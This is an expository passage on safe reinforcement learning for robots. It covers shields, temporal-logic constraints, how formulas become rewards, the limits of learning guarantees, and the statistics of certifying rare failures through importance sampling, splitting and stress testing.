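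In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. Another shield prevented a robot from staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. An undiscounted total of steps on bombs cannot express this rule.

If the model allows for a person stepping out at any blind corner, a shield for G ¬hit would prevent policy C from taking those corners too fast to stop, however rarely people step out. If the model allows people to appear directly in front of a moving robot, the only safe action is to stay parked. If it assumes that people stay behind a painted line, the guarantee ends when someone crosses the line. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an event outside the model also counts as a win for the controller, so the shield allows every action from then on. A designer would need to add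 a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

### Enforcing deadlines during training

Some requirements oblige the robot to act, as well as to avoid things. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, trained a simulated robot that had to keep returning to one of two moving chargers. In episodes of 300 steps, the formula was

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,210]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,90]}\,\text{charger}$$

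At every step from 0 to 210, a visit to a charger must occur within the next 90 steps. The method needs no full model, only upper limits on the speeds of the robot and the chargers and on the disturbances. It calculates how much time the robot has to spare in the worst case:

$$b = \tau - \frac{D + v_{\text{charger}}\,\tau}{v_{\text{robot}} - v_{\text{disturbance}}}$$

Here τ is the time left before the deadline and D is the distance to the charger. Suppose τ is 20 steps and D is 10 m. The charger can move 0.2 m per step and the robot 1 m, and disturbances can slow the robot by 0.1 m per step. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 14 m (10 m plus 20 × 0.2 m) at 0.9 m per step. This takes about 15.6 steps, which leaves 4.4 to spare. The learned policy controls the robot without correction while the spare time is ample. As the spare time runs out, a control barrier function corrects the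 policy's actions to steer the robot towards the charger.

During training, the robot satisfied this formula 99.56% of the time. It satisfied a harder one, with two randomly moving targets and a charger, 95.2% of the time. Most failures were late arrivals, because the method relaxes the deadline when the robot cannot move fast enough to meet it. A short delay may be acceptable for charging but not for leaving a cell before a press closes. The tests used a simplified robot that can immediately move in any direction.

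### Shields when the model is uncertain

Writing the model can be most of the work of building a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this step for a family of grid worlds. A single function call generates the model from the simulator, and the software calculates the risk of every action and hides the unsafe ones from the learner.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities from samples, put a confidence interval around each one, and build the shield for the worst model within the intervals. With 95% confidence, every policy the shield allows satisfies the formula with at least the required probability. Shields built from the best estimates alone often fell below that probability when samples were few. The robust shields stayed above it but earned less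 reward, and with too few samples the method could not build one. Each check used only 15 episodes, so only the theorem supports claims of very low failure rates.

The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure that the robot may still incur. In Wagner and colleagues' example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.1. Action b uses 0.4 and action a uses nothing, so the shield lets the robot choose b with probability 0.25 (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1). Such a shield enforces the stated limit on the probability of failure, so it allows the same risky policy as before. Without further assumptions, samples cannot guarantee that the robot will never fail. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that a transition may be possible even if it never appears in a large sample.

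### Learning the shield during training

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reduces the need for a model by training a backup policy, alongside the task policy, to minimise the probability of violating the formula. Before each action, RECREG estimates the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below a threshold for that step, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

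The per-step thresholds must add up to no more than the allowed probability of violation. If that probability is 1% over 500 steps, equal thresholds would be 0.002% each. Goodall and Belardinelli say equal thresholds are typically too cautious, and suggest subtracting from the allowed probability only the immediate risk of each action taken.

RECREG has three modes, and the guarantee weakens as the robot starts with less information.

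| Mode | How it finds the risk | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculates it from known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Estimates the probabilities from experience | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Learns the risk directly | Once learning has converged |

The number of visits needed can be enormous. In the theorem, it grows with the square of the ratio of the look-ahead to the permitted estimation error, which must be smaller than the threshold. With a look-ahead of 30 steps and a threshold of 0.002%, the squared ratio alone exceeds two trillion visits to every state-action pair, and the theorem multiplies it by the number of states.

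With known probabilities, RECREG earned more than ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the allowed risk among possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG safety | ProbShield safety | RECREG return | ProbShield return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 26.3 | 19.0 |
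| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.995 | 0.966 |

Each method fell slightly short of the requirement once, by about as much as the reported uncertainty.

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a neural version on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One formula required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more than the other methods and had a low violation rate. But the threshold was 1% at every step, and episodes ran for up to 27,000 steps. Over an episode that long, the thresholds add up to 270. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that length.

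In the model-free mode, the robot also has to try actions to learn which ones are dangerous. The convergence proof assumes that during training it tries every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that hit people. This training belongs in a simulator, and the accuracy of the resulting shield is limited by how accurately the simulator models people.

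## What is lost when a formula is turned into a reward?

Shields and constrained methods keep a temporal-logic formula separate from the reward. Many researchers instead convert the formula into a reward so that any standard training algorithm can use it. "Temporal-logic reward shaping" can refer to any of three ways of doing this: adding extra rewards that cannot change which policy is best, rewarding the robot for how strongly a trajectory satisfies the formula, or rewarding it when an automaton built from the formula accepts the trajectory.

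### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A robot rarely finishes a long task by chance early in training, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential can also depend on the automaton's mode. For example, if a robot must visit an inspection station and then a charger, the potential can rise once the robot has visited the station.

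Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal. When the extra rewards are discounted and added up, every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, this leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All trajectories from the same starting state therefore gain the same amount, whatever the robot does, and the policies keep their order.

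For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot enforce a rule. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer gives the automaton's "failed" mode a potential of −100 and every other mode a potential of 0. The step into failure loses 99 points. Each later step in the failed mode earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point. Discounted to the moment of failure, these points total 99, so the robot recovers the whole penalty. Ending the episode at failure does not help, because the proof then requires the final state to have a potential of zero. A designer who leaves it at −100 has added an ordinary penalty and must choose its size correctly.

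Many hints used in practice are not potential-based. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained a cart to balance a pole while visiting region A and then staying in region B. A reward machine gave 1 point per step at first, 2 per step once the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Going on to B earned the most, but some of the ten training runs produced policies that stayed near A and earned around 800 points instead of 3,000. The researchers then wrote an STL formula for being stuck and ended the episode whenever it became true. All ten runs then reached about 3,000. Potential-based shaping gives no such reward for waiting. At γ = 0.99, a robot that waits in a state with a potential of 100 loses 1 point per step.

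### Rewarding the robustness score

The STL robustness score measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies a formula. For the rule "always stay at least 0.5 m from people", the margin at each moment is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m, and the trajectory's score is the smallest of these margins. "Always" and "and" take a minimum, while "eventually" and "or" take a maximum. A trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula, and one with a negative score violates it.

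Using this score as a reward reintroduces averaging, because standard training maximises the expected score. Suppose one policy scores +1 on 99% of runs and −10 on the other 1%, while a second always scores +0.5. The first averages 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so training selects it, although only the first policy ever breaks the rule. The same would be true at any violation rate below about 4.5%.

The average can even favour a policy that usually fails. A policy that scores +10 on 20% of runs and −1 on the rest averages 1.2, which beats one that always scores +1. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, say they avoid maximising expected robustness for this reason.

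The score also measures distance from the boundary, which may have little to do with harm. Under the 0.5 m rule, touching a person scores only −0.5. A robot that stays 1.5 m away on 99% of trips and hits someone on the other 1% therefore has a higher average score (0.985) than one that always stays exactly 1 m away (0.5).

A reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 for violating it would solve this, because the expected reward is then the probability of satisfaction. But the robot would get no guidance before the end of the trajectory, and almost every early attempt at a long task would receive a reward of 0.

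A spatiotemporal tube is a region that moves and changes size over time, built so that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) uses tubes to reward the robot at each step for its distance from the tube's wall, which is positive inside and negative outside. The policy needs only the current state and the time, so it doesn't have to store the trajectory. Building the tubes took about a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour.

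This reward also allows trade-offs. Because it adds up over steps, time near the centre can make up for time outside the tube. For box-shaped tubes, it also adds up over dimensions, so one dimension can make up for another. With equal weights, a cart 0.2 m outside its tube could still earn a positive reward if its pole were perfectly upright in a tube that allows 15 degrees (0.26 radians) either way.

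In the paper's cart-pole test, the trained cart briefly left its tube. Jagabathula and colleagues count its smooth recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down at the boundary, but acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision. Leaving the tube does not necessarily violate the formula, because the tube covers only some of the trajectories that satisfy it. The paper presents three successful case studies, with a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft, but does not report how often the trained controllers satisfied their formulas.

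### Rewarding acceptance by an automaton

For a formula such as "reach the target", an automaton can give a single reward of 1 when it enters its "done" mode. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of success.

Discounting also rewards speed. Suppose a fast route takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time but crashes otherwise, while a slow route takes 100 steps and always succeeds. At γ = 0.99, the fast route has a value of 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.81 and the slow one 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so training selects the fast route despite its 10% chance of a crash. The slow route becomes better only when γ is above about 0.9988. If it took 1,000 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.9999. The right discount factor therefore depends on the environment, which the designer may not know.

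Formulas about endless behaviour need a different acceptance rule. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits certain good modes infinitely often. A Rabin automaton can also list bad modes, which the run may visit only finitely often. An obvious reward for a Rabin automaton gives 1 point for each visit to a good mode and subtracts w points for each visit to a bad one.

Suppose a robot must keep inspecting a machine forever and must eventually stop blocking the fire exit for good. Its reward is 1 for each step it inspects, minus a penalty w for each step it blocks the exit. Under policy X, it has a 60% chance of settling where it can inspect at every step without blocking the exit, and a 40% chance of getting stuck in front of the exit. Under policy Y, it inspects on nine steps out of ten and blocks the exit on every tenth step, forever. X satisfies the formula 60% of the time and Y never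 does. But the average reward per step is 0.6 − 0.4w for X and 0.9 − 0.1w for Y, so Y has the higher average however large the penalty is.

A Büchi automaton has no bad modes to penalise. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. They write that their method, unlike an earlier one based on Rabin automata, can find the best policy even when no policy is certain to satisfy the formula. Their proof covers environments with finitely many states.

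The reward still has to distinguish infinitely many visits from a large finite number. Bozkurt and colleagues adopt a scheme that gives a small reward r in accepting modes. It multiplies later rewards by 1 − r after each step in an accepting mode and by 1 − r² after any other step, so waiting between visits reduces later rewards only slightly. The table shows the scheme applied to two robots that must keep inspecting a machine forever.

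| Behaviour | Satisfies the formula? | Return at r = 0.01 | Return at r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects once every 100 steps, forever | Yes | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Inspects on the first 100 steps, then never again | No | 0.63 | 0.10 |

At r = 0.01, the robot that gives up scores higher. At r = 0.001, the order is correct, but a robot that inspects less often would need an even smaller r. The reward matches the formula exactly only in the limit as r approaches zero. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) points out that researchers have shown for two such schemes that some setting gives the optimal policy, but this setting depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

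Long-run average reward avoids this problem, because a finite delay doesn't affect it. For the rule "never reach the bad state", the robot can receive a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks the rule and 0 afterwards. The long-run average is then 1 on a run that never reaches the bad state and 0 on any other, so its expected value equals the probability of satisfying the rule. In 2024, Le, Wagner and colleagues proved that a finite-memory reward machine can translate any LTL formula into an average reward while preserving the optimum.

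*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives a translation from formulas to rewards that a robot can use while learning in one continuous run, without resets. The translation covers absolute liveness formulas, which no finite beginning can violate, such as "inspect the machine again and again forever". It does not cover "never reach the bad state", which a single step can violate. The basic version also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, so it does not apply where accidents are irreversible.

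### Why a finite number of trials may not be enough

Guaranteeing a good policy after a known amount of training is stronger than guaranteeing eventual convergence to the best policy. Yang and colleagues studied the stronger guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

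They proved that an algorithm can provide this guarantee in every environment if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. This condition holds for "do not hit a person in the first 1,000 steps" but not for "never hit a person".

The proof uses two environments. In both, a robot stands at a junction and can choose between two actions. Each attempt has a small probability p of moving the robot, to a safe place under one action and to a bad state under the other. Otherwise the robot stays at the junction. Once it leaves, it can never return. The environments differ only in which action leads to the safe place, so they look the same until the robot leaves the junction.

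Suppose the rule is "never reach the bad state". A robot that always takes the good action satisfies it with probability one, while a robot that always takes the other action is certain to break it eventually, however small p is. Any policy's probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to the best in both. The same argument applies to the rule "eventually reach the safe place".

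To tell the environments apart, the learner has to see the robot leave the junction at least once. The chance that this does not happen in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, and the learner can then do no better than guess. Keeping the probability of failure to δ therefore requires

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For δ = 5%, the learner needs about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Collecting 2.3 billion samples at 50 decisions a second would take about 533 days. Since p is unknown and could be even smaller, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. A simulator that can restart the robot in any state doesn't help, because the learner in the proof can already sample any state and action.

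Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this problem. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more and more samples for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy. The theorem implies that no finite number of samples can guarantee success in every environment, but training may still succeed in a particular one.

A fixed horizon restores the guarantee because very rare events then matter less. If p is one in a billion, a robot that takes the wrong action for 1,000 steps has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the bad state. If p is large enough to matter over 1,000 steps, a learner can discover it with a manageable number of samples. The horizon could cover a robot's whole working life, but ten years of continuous work at 50 decisions a second is about 16 billion steps.

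Knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities also restores the guarantee. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, a learner that has tried an action many thousands of times has very likely seen every possible result. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that uses such a bound. A designer might know the bound for a simple simulator but is unlikely to know it for a building with people in it.

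*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) later proved that an objective is learnable if events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. Discounted reward meets this condition: with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 adds at most 0.0043 to the return. The result also covers reward machines with discounting and one of the Büchi-automaton rewards with its settings held fixed. A designer who wants "never reach the bad state" can therefore use either a learnable reward that may rank policies wrongly or the exact formula, without a guarantee of learning that holds in every environment.

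### Reward machines for deadlines

Bozkurt and colleagues aim to maximise the probability of satisfying an STL formula. They translate the formula into a timed automaton, from which they build a reward machine. When an event starts a deadline, the machine adds a memory entry with its own clock. The policy takes these entries as input, so it doesn't need the whole history.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to controlling a robotic hand. In each, a position signal had to go above 3 and then below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder formula also required the signal to return to the central region within 30 steps of any visit to a target. The learned policies satisfied the easier formula 100% of the time. On the harder one, their satisfaction rates were optimal or near-optimal, while methods that used the robustness score as a reward did much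 worse, even when the policy could see the past 500 steps. The published curves somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the plotting procedure first replaces each value with the highest one nearby.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability one. The proof applies to "always stay in range", where the automaton accepts from the first step. For "reach the target", any steps before the robot arrives keep the return below 1, so the proof doesn't apply. The machine also gives each new deadline half the remaining weight and leaves the other half for everything that comes later. The tenth deadline gets only about 0.1% of the weight, so missing it has little effect on the reward.

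### Choosing the times before training the policy

A formula such as "visit A and B within 160 steps" doesn't specify when to visit each place, which makes it hard to reward progress. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) chooses the times first, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120. The policy then receives rewards for approaching and reaching each goal on schedule. A critic learns which schedules are promising, and the method samples those more often.

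They tested ten formulas on each of five simulated robots and trained each policy seven times.

| Robot | TGPO success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane | 87.5% | 84.1% for the best rival |
| Quadrotor drone | 86.5% | Under 10% for most rivals |
| Four-legged "ant" | 61.6% | Under 10% for most rivals |

The comparison favoured the other methods, which had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the one with the best robustness score, while TGPO had one attempt, with a schedule chosen by its critic.

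On the point robot, Meng and colleagues also measured how much each part of the reward contributed. With only the robustness score, the success rate was 11.7%. Adding a penalty for breaking avoidance rules raised it to 46.9%, and adding a reward for approaching the current goal raised it to 84.6%. The full method reached 89.0% in this experiment, so most of its success came from the hand-designed penalty and goal reward.

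These hints reintroduce the problem of choosing weights. A robot earns 20 points for reaching a goal and loses between 1.5 and 3.5 points, depending on the robot, for each step remaining after it breaks an avoidance rule. The penalty for breaking a rule near the end of an episode is therefore small, although the robot also loses its bonus for completing the task safely. TGPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy and does not handle formulas that require reaching a goal repeatedly forever. Its success rates also count both late arrivals and broken avoidance rules as failures, so the ant's 38% failure rate doesn't show how often it entered a forbidden area.

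### Keeping safety out of the reward

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL), by Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, uses the automaton to separate the task from its safety rules. For each mode, ACQL extracts the goals that would make progress and the conditions the robot must maintain to avoid failure. One critic learns the task reward. To speed this up, ACQL reuses failed attempts as if the place the robot reached had been the goal. A second critic learns to predict the smallest safety margin that will follow each action. The robot then picks the action with the highest task value among those with a predicted margin above zero.

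The table gives ACQL's success rates for three simulated robots, averaged over five training runs with 16 test episodes each.

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal 1, then goal 2 | 83.8% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Reach both goals in any order | 98.8% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Avoid a region until goal 1, then reach goal 2 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
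| Visit two goals repeatedly and always avoid a region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Two other methods never exceeded 15% on the three tasks with a region to avoid. One ended training episodes when the robot broke a safety rule, and the other subtracted 1,000 points. The second method did well on the two tasks without safety rules, and with the point mass it beat ACQL on both.

The 60% in the table is the average of five very different training runs. The standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points is possible only if three runs succeeded in every test episode and the other two failed in every one.

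Manganaris and colleagues also replaced the smallest safety margin with a discounted total of costs. Even with the best of four cost limits, success on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They argue that predicting whether a violation will happen is easier than predicting a total, and these results support that claim for their method.

However, the safety critic still averages the smallest margin from each possible future, so good results can offset failures, as in Rao and colleagues' method. If the margin were always 1 or −1, an action would pass even if it broke the rule on 49% of attempts. The paper concludes that the final policy never breaks a safety rule if that is possible, but this follows only if each action's result is certain or the safety limit is strict enough to exclude every risky action.

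## How many trials does it take to show that a catastrophe is rare?

Even with the right specification, a designer still has to find out whether the trained policy meets it. Yang and colleagues proved that when a rule applies forever, no fixed number of trials can guarantee successful learning. For trips of limited length, a finite number of trials is enough, but that number is very large if the catastrophe is rare.

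### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails on a fraction p of its trips, independently of one another. The chance that n trips all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with n clean trips is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 episodes without a failure, the number in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, a designer can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trips without a failure, or 41 years for a robot that makes 200 trips a day. If one trip fails, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

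A simulator can run three million trips much sooner, but they measure the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the real robot. The count also starts again whenever the designer retrains the policy. Testing many policies and choosing the one with the best results weakens the evidence too. If 50 policies each fail on 3% of trips, on average two or three of them will complete 100 trips without a failure.

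Testing a robot controller can take more episodes than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand in fewer than 300,000 episodes. The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required about 330,000 test episodes.

Estimating a failure rate takes more trials than detecting a failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) reports that a simulated robot dog failed on about 3.6 runs in 10,000, or one in 2,800. Estimating that rate with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate takes 100 failures, which means about 280,000 runs.

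### Training on accidents that do not happen

If an accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode, about 90% of training batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no accident (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A cost critic trained on such a batch has no accident to learn from. Suppose the accident has a cost of one million and the budget is 25 per episode. The true expected cost is 100, four times the budget. In about nine batches out of ten, the measured cost is zero, so the multiplier falls. In a batch with one accident, the average cost is 1,000, so the multiplier jumps.

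Ordinary data can also obscure rare events during training. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, assume that only rare events indicate how the network should change, and that the contributions of ordinary data average to zero but are individually as large as those of rare events. Under these assumptions, including ordinary data multiplies the variance of the training signal by at least 1/p, where p is the probability of a rare event. For a 1-in-10,000 event, that is at least 10,000. Liu and Feng say that real training meets these assumptions only approximately, and that the problem gets worse as a controller improves because its remaining failures become rarer.

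### Why large costs and small tails are hard to measure

Raising the cost assigned to an accident makes an expected-cost limit stricter but no easier to check. In the earlier example, a budget of 25 and a cost of 25 million for hitting a person cap the accident rate at one in a million trips. A policy exactly at that limit has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 trips without an accident, which gives a measured cost of zero. One accident in those trips gives a measured cost of 250, ten times the budget. If the probability of an accident is p per trip, the standard error of the average cost over n trips is about 1/√(np) of the expected cost, whatever cost is assigned to the accident. At one accident per million trips, reducing that error to 10% takes 100 million trips.

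Tail averages are noisier than means because they depend on fewer trips. Even if costs follow a bell curve, estimating CVaR at α = 0.1 as precisely as the mean takes about 3.7 times as many trips. At α = 0.01 it takes about 21 times as many.

Learning a policy that optimises a tail measure is harder in the same way. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), optimising the CVaR of a total requires about 1/α times as many samples as optimising its average. Iterated CVaR, which considers the worst fraction α of outcomes at every step, is harder still. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) shows that the number of samples grows as 1/α², so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires 100 times as many.

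### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If p(τ) is the normal probability of a trajectory and q(τ) is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}$$

Suppose a person steps out in front of a warehouse robot on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the person in 30% of those cases. The true accident rate is then 3 in 100,000 trips. The tester makes a person step out on half of all simulated trips, so each of those trips has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 simulated trips there are about 150 collisions, and the estimate is 150 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00003, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 7.5% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would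 need nearly six million trips for the same precision.

Importance sampling depends on knowing how often people step out. If the real figure is 1 trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more runs won't reveal the error. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have the explicit probability model that the method needs.

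Long trajectories cause another difficulty, because the weight is a product of one ratio per step. Over 200 steps, ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 190 million and ratios of 0.9 to less than one billionth. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) address this by training a network to choose disturbances according to the current state, in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They tested it on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the average error over ten estimates, as a percentage of the true failure rate.

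| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Error, ordinary simulation | Error, learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 9% |

For the F-16, ordinary simulation would need over a million runs to reduce the error to 9%. For the pendulum, a simpler form of importance sampling that ignored the state produced falls in only one of the two directions and underestimated the failure rate by about half.

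He and colleagues used importance sampling to compare their robot dog before and after further training, with about 120,000 runs for each version. The original version would have failed about 43 times in ordinary simulation, but it failed at least 681 times on the altered terrain. The estimated failure rate fell from 3.6 to 1.5 in 10,000 after the further training. They also weighted 50 trials on a physical arm, but the weights were so uneven that the trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

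### Why a guarantee still needs many runs

These estimates can be accurate without coming with a guarantee. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs. A fraction m of the runs start in a region where failures seem likely, and the rest start as they would in normal use. This keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − m). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

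$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-m)}$$

where Z̄ and V̂ are the mean and variance of the weighted failures. In a drone simulation with a million runs and β of one in a million, this bound was 1.38%. The standard bound for ordinary simulation was 1.43%, and the true rate was about 1.37%.

For very rare failures, the new bound is weaker than the rule of three. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is at least 8.6/N, so certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes more than 8.6 million runs. Testing mainly under suspicious conditions reveals little about failures elsewhere, and a guarantee that assumes nothing about where failures occur must allow for them.

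### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps towards it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the idea to Kahn and Harris in 1951. The tester scores each run by how close it came to failure and sets thresholds progressively closer to failure. The failure probability is the product of the chances of passing each threshold after passing the one before.

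For a warehouse robot, the tester could simulate 1,000 trips and keep the 100 that came closest to a collision. The threshold is the distance that all 100 came within. The simulator copies each of these trips up to the moment it crossed the threshold, then continues the copies with new random events until there are 1,000 trips again. Six such stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, reach an event with a probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, these 6,000 runs estimate that probability with a standard error of about 23% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million runs to be as precise.

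Splitting needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state and a score that rises as failure approaches. It has no intermediate steps to use when an accident comes without warning, such as a sudden brake failure. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) use the STL robustness score to measure closeness to failure. They tested a simulated car changing lanes, with sensor errors modelled on real lidar data.

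| Traffic rule | Violation rate in 100,000 runs | Ordinary simulation, 250 runs | Learned importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.0007% | 0.88% |
| Avoid unnecessary braking | 0.20% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.15% |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.47% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0 | 0 | 0.035% |

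Splitting was the only method that gave usable estimates for the second and third rules. On the rarest violation, its average estimate was seven times the reference figure, which is itself uncertain because it rests on about five violations. Splitting also used more runs than ordinary simulation. It starts with 250 and adds 25 partial runs at each stage, so reaching a rate of 0.2% takes about 59 stages, or nearly 1,500 partial runs. The learned importance sampler did worse despite using 2,500 full runs. It produced more and more failures of the third rule, but they were so improbable that its estimate fell almost to zero.

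### Searching for failures

A tester who wants to find a failure but doesn't need to estimate its probability can search for one directly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) describes training a second learner to control the disturbances and find the most likely path to failure. The method was first applied to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions between aircraft.

Uesato and colleagues dealt with the shortage of failures by learning from weaker versions of the same controller. Early in training, their humanoid fell often, which gave a network enough examples to predict which starting positions were dangerous. The table shows how many episodes it took to test the final controllers with and without this network. The first two rows are medians over five controllers, and the last two are the numbers of episodes needed for an estimate within a factor of three of the truth,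 with 95% confidence.

| Aim | Ordinary testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a driving crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a humanoid fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Estimation saves less because it has to cover every way of failing, whereas a search can stop at the first failure it finds. The predictor also relies on the final controller failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor directs tests to the wrong places.

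Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied such searches to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. In 2,000 simulations with random sensor noise, the truck never collided, which by the rule of three puts the collision rate below about 0.15%. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 test runs. A second method, which trains a generative model to produce dangerous noise, caused them in 3.1%.

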